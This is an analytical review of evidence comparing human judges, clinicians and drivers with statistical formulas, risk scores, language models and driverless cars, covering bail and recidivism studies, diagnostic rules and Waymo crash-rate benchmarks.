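where *r* is the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes. *P* is how well a linear formula can predict the outcomes from the available facts, and *S* is how well a linear formula can predict her judgements from the same facts. *G* is the correlation between those two formulas' predictions, so it measures how good her weights are. *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if she knows something useful that a linear formula misses.

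A model of the judge is perfectly consistent and has no such extra knowledge, so its accuracy is *GP*. Suppose *P* is 0.7, *G* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.8. The model's accuracy is then 0.63. The judge's accuracy is 0.50 if *C* is zero, and 0.54 if *C* is 0.08, the average that Kaufmann and colleagues quote from earlier research. The judge beats the model only if *C* is above about 0.29.

Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed 31 studies with 1,055 participants. Earlier reviews had found only a slight gain from replacing judges with models of themselves. The gain was larger once Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the studies.

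People also lack the feedback that statisticians use to build formulas. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a doctor often never learns whether a diagnosis was right, because the patient doesn't return or sees someone else. But feedback may not be enough. In a 1965 experiment by Goldberg, judges learned immediately after each of 861 trials whether they had been right, and were still much less accurate than a formula that gave four test scores equal weight. Grove and Meehl report that when feedback helped at all, it brought weaker clinicians closer to the better ones but didn't make the better ones more accurate than the formula. They add that a statistician could use the same feedback to improve the formula.

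### The broken leg

The most serious objection to formulas is that a person may notice a rare fact that settles the case. Meehl raised it himself in 1954. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then we learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody should follow the formula. Similarly, a doctor may hear from a patient about an allergy that isn't in the records. Each such fact is rare, but there are many kinds, so together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

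Grove and Meehl reply that the professor's leg cast is unusual because anyone can see it and everyone knows what it prevents. When a parole board decides that a prisoner's new girlfriend will keep him out of trouble, it can't be sure that the relationship exists or that it will have that effect.

They also argue that, on average, departing from the formula does not improve clinicians' accuracy. A clinician and a formula are equally accurate on cases where the two agree, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, but the studies show that they generally don't.

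But that average covers two kinds of disagreement, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Sometimes a clinician departs from the formula because she has noticed a broken leg. At other times she has simply weighted the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. The good departures may be real but outnumbered. Take 1,000 invented yes/no cases:

| | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 800 | 600 | 600 |
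| She has noticed a special fact | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| She has weighted ordinary facts differently | 170 | 61 | 109 |
| Total | 1,000 | 685 | 715 |

The clinician is less accurate than the formula (68.5% against 71.5%), although she is right in 80% of the 30 cases with special facts. Someone who followed her in those 30 cases and the formula in the rest would score 73.3%. If she ignored the special facts and judged the other cases as before, her score would fall to 66.7%.

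Grove and Meehl recommend that clinicians generally follow the formula and set a high threshold for departing from it. But a clinician may feel that she has seen something special when she has only weighted the facts badly. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians can distinguish such cases from real exceptions. Records from courts where judges see a score and may overrule it now offer some evidence.

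### Diagnostic rules against doctors

Formulas have done less well against doctors diagnosing patients in front of them. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies that compared doctors' judgement with diagnostic rules in the same patients. The studies covered 13 conditions, most often blood clots in the lungs or legs. The review included only studies that used an objective reference test and a rule that researchers had tested on a different population from the one used to develop it.

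The comparisons between the rule and the doctors measured how many patients each cleared, and how many of those patients turned out to have the disease. The rule and the doctors missed similar proportions in 36 of 46 comparisons. The rule missed a smaller proportion in 2, but only by flagging more healthy people. It missed a larger proportion in the other 8, and fewer false alarms made up for this in only 2 of those 8.

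Sanders and colleagues conclude that rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". That slightly understates the rules' value, because in 9 of the 36 comparisons with similar misses the rule cleared more patients, which spares people unnecessary tests. Still, this is a much weaker result for formulas than Grove and colleagues found.

One of the studies shows why it can be hard to say whether people or formulas do better. Doctors assessed 8,138 emergency patients for a blood clot in the lungs, and 561 had one. Researchers counted a patient as cleared if the doctor put the chance below 15%. They also applied the PERC rule, a checklist that clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. The numbers below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

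| | Doctors | PERC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clots missed, of 561 | 163 | 22 |
| Patients wrongly flagged, of 7,577 without a clot | 2,350 | 5,680 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 30% |

The rule is far less accurate but finds about 140 more clots, with about 24 extra false alarms for each. It is the better choice if missing a clot does more than 24 times as much harm as testing someone needlessly. However, the doctors could also have missed fewer clots by clearing only patients they thought had less than, say, a 5% chance of a clot. Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences in their review reflect such choices of threshold rather than differences in skill.

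A doctor and a rule can perform almost identically when their thresholds are close. In another study, of 7,940 emergency patients, doctors' own estimates identified 69% of those with a lung clot and cleared 70% of those without one. The Wells score, a standard points system, identified 68% and cleared 72%.

The doctors in this review had the advantage of examining real patients, so they could use whatever they noticed. In 33 of the 46 comparisons they also recorded information in a structured form, often the same items that the rule uses, which may have made their judgement more consistent. Of the 31 studies, 27 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The most common problem was that the people who interpreted the reference test may have known what the doctor or the rule had concluded. In most of the studies where researchers applied the rule afterwards, they may also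 have known the true diagnosis, which would have favoured the rules.

### The dispute over predicting reoffending

COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use, estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave only sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

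Pooling people's answers raised their accuracy to 67%, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*. This would be expected if much of the individual error was random variation from person to person. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, a group that included staff of the US federal courts, responded with their own study, *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. In its full title, they claim that an algorithm was more accurate than individuals and as good as a group of 20 lay people.

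In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested whether the conditions of Dressel and Farid's study had helped its participants. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, feedback that judges rarely get. Almost half of the defendants (48%) had reoffended, so reoffending was not a rare outcome that participants might overestimate. Participants also saw only a few facts about each defendant, all of them useful.

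Lin and colleagues varied these conditions in a study of 645 online participants, who made 50 predictions each. The table gives accuracy on the Broward County data, first for rearrest for any crime and then for rearrest for a violent crime. The last row shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| | Any crime (48% rearrested) | Violent crime (11% rearrested) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
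| People with feedback (last 10 answers) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Always the commoner answer | 52% | 89% |

For rearrest for any crime, Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid. For violent crime, people without feedback made 40 errors in 100 cases. At most 11 of those could have been missed offenders, so at least 29 were false alarms. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was.

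COMPAS's 89% is not evidence of skill either, because predicting that nobody will be rearrested scores the same. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. In two other datasets, some participants saw ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. In one of these datasets, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that participants with the extra facts judged riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the risk tool in use there and 80% for the researchers' own model. The extra facts improved the model's ranking but hardly changed people's.

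*Scientific American* reported that the original researchers contested these results. The two experiments agree where their conditions match, so the dispute is largely about which conditions resemble a court. Judges usually lack quick feedback and see a lot of information. However, both experiments recruited all their participants online, so neither measured how accurate judges are. They also measured reoffending by rearrest or return to prison, which misses crimes that the police never discover.

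### Comparisons with language models

Recent studies compare people with large language models, which can answer questions from written descriptions and images without anyone first choosing the relevant facts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) write that earlier research often found such models as accurate as doctors, and sometimes more accurate. They tested GPT-4 on 20 cases with CT or MRI scans from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which also supplied the correct diagnoses.

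GPT-4's accuracy depended on how the researchers asked. It was right in 75% of cases when it gave only a diagnosis and in 80% when it reasoned step by step. When it listed five possible diagnoses, its first choice was right in 65% of cases, and the list included the correct diagnosis in 80%. The difference between 65% and 80% is only three of the 20 cases. If the cases were a random sample, a score of 80% would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 94%.

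The study recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Those who diagnosed the cases without help were right 77.6% of the time on the cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were either sound in all three formats or faulty in all three. This figure can't be compared directly with GPT-4's scores, which cover all 20 cases. Adding radiologists would not settle which is better, because there are too few cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may do considerably better.

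The comparison by Shi and colleagues described earlier used far more questions, though its participants were online workers rather than professionals. Claude Sonnet was slightly more accurate overall than committees of three workers, but when only one of the two was right, it was the committee 45% of the time.

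## Judges and hiring managers who can overrule a score

In the comparisons above, the researchers knew how each case had turned out. Bail records don't show this for every case, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back to court if the judge had released him. This is called the selective labels problem.

Take ten invented defendants. A judge detains three of them, and an algorithm would also detain three, but not the same three.

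| Defendants | Judge | Algorithm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Releases | Releases | All appear in court |
| 5 | Releases | Detains | Appears |
| 6 | Releases | Releases | Misses court |
| 7 | Releases | Detains | Misses court |
| 8 and 9 | Detains | Releases | Nobody knows what they would have done |
| 10 | Detains | Detains | Nobody knows what this person would have done |

The judge made two visible mistakes when she released defendants 6 and 7. Her three detentions may all have been necessary or all needless, so her accuracy could be anything from 50% to 80%. If the algorithm had decided, defendant 6 would still have missed court, and defendants 8 and 9 might have. The algorithm's decisions would have led to one, two or three missed court dates, compared with the judge's two, so we can't tell from the records which of them is better.

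Real records can be just as inconclusive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges with a risk score. The share of judges who did worse than the score ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released or that every one would have misbehaved.

One way to fill the gap is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. If defendant 8 has the same age, charge and criminal record as defendant 5, he would presumably have appeared too. But the judge may have detained him because he told her he wouldn't come back, which the database doesn't record. Some detained defendants also have no similar released defendants to be compared with. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning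 under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If an algorithm learns only from released defendants, its predictions about such people are guesses.

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, trained three kinds of model on Pennsylvania court cases and treated the missing outcomes in five ways. One method kept the court's own records, which count a detained person's presence as an appearance. Another assumed that everyone in detention would have failed to appear. The choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, and each method relies on an assumption that nobody can check.

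### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues avoided much of this guesswork in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). Which judge hears a case often depends only on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse receive similar defendants, but some release more than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 such defendants.

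1. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court.
2. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk.
3. The researchers work out what would have happened if the 10 riskiest had been in jail as well. They know how all 10 behaved, because the lenient judge released them. Say 7 of the 10 missed court.
4. That leaves 80 people at liberty and 11 missed court dates. The strict judge also left 80 at liberty, but 14 of hers missed court, so she detained the wrong people.

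The method only ever adds detentions to the lenient judge's decisions, so it never needs to know what a detained person would have done.

The comparison depends on several assumptions. The two judges' defendants must be alike. Kleinberg and colleagues report that defendants' recorded characteristics appear unrelated to a judge's leniency among cases from the same borough, courthouse, weekday and year, but nobody can check the unrecorded ones. The lenient judge must not be unusually good at choosing her own ten detentions, because the algorithm would then get credit for her skill. The researchers present evidence against such a difference in skill. Judges must also affect missed court dates only by choosing whom to release. If the lenient judge made her defendants check in by phone every week, for example, the comparison would be unfair to the strict one. Finally, both judges must be trying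 to prevent the outcome that the algorithm predicts.

### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues had data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law requires bail judges there to consider only the risk that a defendant will not return to court, so missed court dates were the main outcome. Their algorithm combined many small decision trees, and the researchers tested it on cases they had not used to build it.

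Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear. These figures alone don't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, since they may have known and accepted it. But if strict judges simply tolerated less risk than lenient ones, their extra detentions would come from the riskiest defendants. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of those detentions came from that group.

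Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges detained an extra 13.0% of defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. If they had detained people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by detaining only an extra 6.3% of defendants.

The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision. It could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without detaining more people, or detain about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These figures are less secure than the comparison of judges because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges had detained, and the researchers had to estimate those people's behaviour from that of similar released defendants. They report broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see that the data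 did not show. They also note that judges might not follow such an algorithm.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes judges who gave too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people facing a serious charge as if they were dangerous.

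Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's test of clinicians against models of themselves, using judges instead. They trained a model to predict whether a judge would release each defendant, and simulated releasing people in the order of those predictions. The model did much better than the judges. Judges have information that the model lacks, such as a defendant's manner in court, but on balance this information seems to have made their predictions worse.

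### Overriding a score

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States who could overrule risk scores. The judges receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report recommends release, release with regular check-ins or detention. It also includes facts that the scores don't use, such as a detailed description of the charges.

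A judge may override the recommendation because she wants to release more people, which isn't a mistake in prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they ask how often the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

To answer this, the researchers need to know how the whole low-scoring group would behave if released, including people whom some judges detained. They estimate it from the trend across judges who receive similar cases. Suppose that when judges release 80% of this group, 14% of those released commit misconduct, and when judges release 90%, 15% do. Extending the line suggests that 16% would if a judge released everyone. The trend might not continue in a straight line, but the researchers got similar results when they allowed it to bend and when they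 extended it only as far as the most lenient judge.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random, and 90% did worse than the score. The other 10% did better, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so that group is only about six people.

These results are evidence about whether judges can recognise real exceptions, as in the broken-leg problem. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from facts the score also used. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so their additional information must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, as the New York judges had.

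The records show some of what misled the weaker judges. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. In a survey, they attached more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

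A court would find it hard to identify the better judges without this kind of analysis. They and the other judges overrode the score about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, and the two groups had similar experience and politics. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Employers have the same gap in their records, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule a hiring test. Angelova and colleagues report that managers who overrode the test more often made worse hires. If managers mostly overrode it when they knew something useful, one would expect those who did so more often to make better hires. But a manager with weak applicants might both override more often and hire worse people, so this pattern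 alone doesn't show that the overrides caused the worse hires.

Evidence from medicine is also divided. According to Angelova and colleagues, a 2021 study of patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from treatment guidelines. A 2022 study found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

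### Experiments that give some people the score

Angelova and colleagues had no group of judges who worked without the score, so they can't tell from their results whether it improved judges' decisions. That would require an experiment. Green and Chen (2019) ran one with lay participants, who predicted defendants' behaviour either with or without a risk score. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the results, participants who saw the score were more accurate than those who didn't, but much less accurate than the score alone, so they would have done better on average by accepting every prediction. The score lowered false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

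In another 2019 experiment, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases, which suggests one reason why a good score may help so little.

In the Dane County trial described earlier and analysed by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, in a random selection of real bail cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it the first field trial of its kind and report that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time when they saw it. Judges would have made some of those decisions without it. Seeing the score did not significantly change how often judges released people who went on to reoffend or were needlessly harsh to people who didn't, and this held across gender and race.

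The trial had 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of them. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance could produce a difference of up to about four percentage points. The trial therefore makes a large effect unlikely, but the score could have improved or worsened outcomes by two or three points without the researchers detecting it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the court had simply followed the score, it would have made more errors than the judges did, mainly by demanding cash bail from people who would not have reoffended.

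### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who decided | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Judges who had not seen the algorithm's predictions | The algorithm |
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges who saw a score | The score alone in 90% of comparisons with a judge, the judge with the score in 10% |
| Green and Chen | Lay people with or without a score | The score alone, followed by people who saw it |
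| Dane County trial | Judges with or without a score | Judges, whether or not they saw the score |

The Dane County score may have performed worse partly because of its threshold. The researchers judged its recommendations as they stood, and a score that ranks defendants well will still make many errors if it recommends cash bail too readily. Angelova and colleagues removed this problem by adjusting the threshold to match each judge's release rate. The Dane County score might have looked better under the same method.

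The scores also differ. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its own score and updated it several times to fit recent defendants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to do this and use a tool built for another population, so its published accuracy may not apply to them.

The New York algorithm was more elaborate than the tools courts generally use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working system in this field that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. But complexity probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Angelova and colleagues report that the simple points system in the city they studied performed about as well as an algorithm like New York's.

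Before-and-after comparisons look more favourable to scores, but are hard to interpret. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 such observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after risk assessments were introduced, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after courts across the state began using a risk assessment. They warn that such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, which makes their separate effect difficult to measure.

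Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most a modest effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also see no evidence so far that judges rely too much on scores, and cite a Virginia sentencing study in which the recommendations' influence declined over time. But frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias. A judge who rejects 30% of recommendations may reject mostly good ones and accept the bad ones without checking. Testing for this requires her catch rate, the share of bad recommendations she rejects, which selective labels make very difficult to measure.

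### Judges with other goals

Suppose the judge in the first example knew that defendant 7 would probably miss court, but released her because she was the only carer for two small children. The table counts this as a mistake, even though the judge predicted correctly and was pursuing a goal that isn't part of the algorithm. If many apparent errors are like this, the studies measure a difference in values rather than in skill. Researchers call this problem omitted payoffs.

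Kleinberg's and Angelova's teams both chose bail partly because the law there leaves little room for other goals. Judges in New York may consider only the risk of flight, and judges in the mid-Atlantic city are explicitly instructed to consider only misconduct before trial. A judge who releases a mother out of mercy is therefore departing from her legal task, but she hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that if judges have goals of their own, one can still say that they do worse than the score at their legal task, but not that poor prediction is the only reason.

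Judges might care about racial equality, or worry more about violence than about missed court dates, so Kleinberg and colleagues also tested their algorithm against these goals. They found that it could reduce missed court dates, detention and racial disparities at the same time. It also reduced violent crime, even though they had trained it only on missed court dates. When they trained it on violent crime instead, it could cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without more detentions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges who favour people with jobs or spouses.

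Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They repeated the analysis separately by race, age, education and severity of the charge. Much of the gap remained within age groups, for example, which suggests that leniency to the young wasn't the only reason judges did badly.

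These tests work best for goals that depend on recorded facts. If the court's data don't show who has children at home, a judge who is lenient with carers will look inconsistent, and a model of her decisions may appear to outperform her because it can't reproduce that leniency. Unrecorded facts are less likely to explain the weaker judges' reactions to other people's crimes. A violent arrest in an unrelated case doesn't change the next defendant's children, job or charge. It might make a judge more cautious in general, but a more cautious judge would start by detaining more of the riskiest defendants, and these judges detained more low-risk people.

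Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the larger claims. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's was clearly better in the kinds of case where they make such mistakes. Replacing all their decisions could be better or worse, depending on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

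The objection is much stronger in sentencing, where the law lets judges consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. In 2003 Virginia introduced a score that recommends some offenders for alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. A judge who rejected a recommendation might have predicted the offender's behaviour accurately but thought that the crime deserved prison. However, judges' departures from the advice were also associated with longer sentences for black offenders, which no legitimate goal would explain.

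### Similar cases before different judges

Comparing lenient and strict judges works only because judges treat similar defendants differently. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this difference using 22,361 bail hearings from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates at these hearings decided whether to release defendants without requiring money up front. The same magistrate made the same decision in two similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

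For most magistrates, a model built from a few yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, past warrants and pending cases reproduced at least 85% of their decisions. But the questions differed between magistrates, and two magistrates' models disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or under.

Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% agreement as close to random guessing, but magistrates granted this kind of release in only 17.5% of cases overall. Two magistrates who each granted it at random at that rate would agree about 71% of the time, because both would usually refuse. The 55% figure suggests either that some magistrates grant release far more often than others, or that the researchers' sample was more evenly divided between grants and refusals than the full set of cases.

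The study measures consistency but has no data on how the defendants later behaved. It therefore can't show which magistrates were right, or whether they disagreed about the risk or about how much risk to accept. A score would be the same for cases with the same recorded facts, but it could be consistently wrong.

The figures also exclude about 18% of cases, which the researchers removed before measuring consistency because no good simple model of the magistrate could reproduce them. They read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and found an explanation every time. Some forms contained errors, and some magistrates knew about charges in other counties. In other cases, the magistrate had responded to details that the data don't record. For instance, two defendants faced family assault charges of the same legal class. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released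 him. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and did not get the same release. A score based only on the county's data could not have distinguished the two assaults.

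## Crash rates of human drivers, automated cars and drivers who supervise automation

Bail records list every decision but lack some of the outcomes. In driving, serious crashes are easy to detect, but nobody counts the decisions that drivers get right, so researchers cannot calculate errors per decision. They instead report crashes per million miles and call the distance driven "exposure".

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the crash rates of human drivers and Waymo, a robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 64 crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police. Human drivers in the same urban areas had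 about 900,000 reported crashes in 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 60% to 75% lower.

Both figures count vehicles in crashes, so that they can be compared fairly. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo points out that, per million miles, this is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company that counts each of its own cars that crashes has to compare its rate with the second figure, or its cars will look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as they are.

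### Waymo's published record

Waymo regularly updates its own comparison with human drivers, using methods from peer-reviewed papers. The latest of these papers covered 56.7 million miles. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table sorts crashes on ordinary streets by severity. Its confidence intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts, with the human rate taken as exact.

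| Crash class | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The reduction in the most serious class of crashes has been fairly stable. It was 92% over 170.7 million miles in Waymo's figures to December 2025, and 94% over more than 220 million miles in the figures to March 2026, which Waymo (2026) published that June.

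The cars reduce some types of crash more than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. In most rear-end crashes, another driver hits the automated car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crash without using mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas the two were equally common for human drivers.

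### How the benchmark affects the result

The intervals in the table account only for chance, and choices about the human benchmark can matter more, such as how to allow for unreported crashes. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any physical contact involving an automated car, whereas people don't report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

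Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Counting every report would have given Waymo's driverless cars a rate of about 7 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. Their judgements were subjective, but at least two of the three authors had to agree on each, and they counted every "maybe" against the automated cars.

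Whether a car was towed is a poor substitute for such judgements. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

Location makes a still larger difference. Waymo excludes motorways from both the human and the Waymo data, and gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, its human injury crash rates exceed those of Teoh and colleagues by roughly the adjustment for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and theirs is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of this gap. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the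 city, where traffic is denser.

Waymo's method seems the better match in principle, but the company's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on that method. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds there. In Austin they found slightly more crashes than among human drivers, but that result is based on only two crashes.

Neither comparison adjusts for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual totals or averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the IIHS study, about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night than human drivers do, the missing adjustment makes them look worse than they are.

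Empty cars, by contrast, make automated driving look safer, because their crashes have fewer people to injure. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the difference between automated and human crashes in how often someone is hurt. But occupancy can't easily explain the whole result, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

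The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes automated cars prevent if they replace average driving, but a careful driver is harder to beat. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards: Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road, and the "careful and competent" driver proposed by Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers in the same way, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

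Robotaxis may also replace professional drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* promoted a finding that Waymo had more crashes causing death or serious injury per mile than New York's taxis and ride-hail cars. The researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on an article by Nessen (2026). Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars, at least, don't seem to explain Waymo's advantage.

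Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collects further objections from independent researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said in January that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, released as a preprint in July, partly addresses his objection, but it relies on Waymo's self-reported mileage. Koopman argues that the count should restart after a major software update because the new version may be more dangerous. Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that companies don't disclose enough about the remote staff who help the cars. This matters when comparing people with machines because the "machine-alone" record includes some human help.

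### How many miles a fatal crash comparison needs

By the time of Zipper's article, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either. According to *Data*, an article on the company's Phoenix record, one of these crashes happened in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another driver, who fled.

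Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two deaths in 127 million miles is a higher rate than the American average of one in about 80 million. But this compares a count of Waymo vehicles in fatal crashes with a count of deaths. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death over both cars' miles, although both cars were in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles in fatal crashes, and found one for every 45 million miles that people drove on ordinary streets in the four areas they studied. At that rate, human drivers would average 2.8 such vehicles in 127 million miles. Waymo's two is lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

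Suppose a driverless fleet really has half the human rate of fatal crashes. How far must it drive to show this?

1. In 1.13 billion miles, human drivers would average 25 fatal crashes and the fleet 12.5.
2. The actual numbers vary by luck. A fleet no safer than people would have 15 or fewer about 2% of the time, so a count of 15 or below is good evidence that the fleet is safer.
3. The safer fleet has about an 80% chance of a count that low. With much less driving, it would probably fail the test despite being twice as safe.

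Larger differences take fewer miles to detect. The same calculation gives about 250 million miles if the fleet's true rate is 90% lower, and about 8 billion if it is 20% lower.

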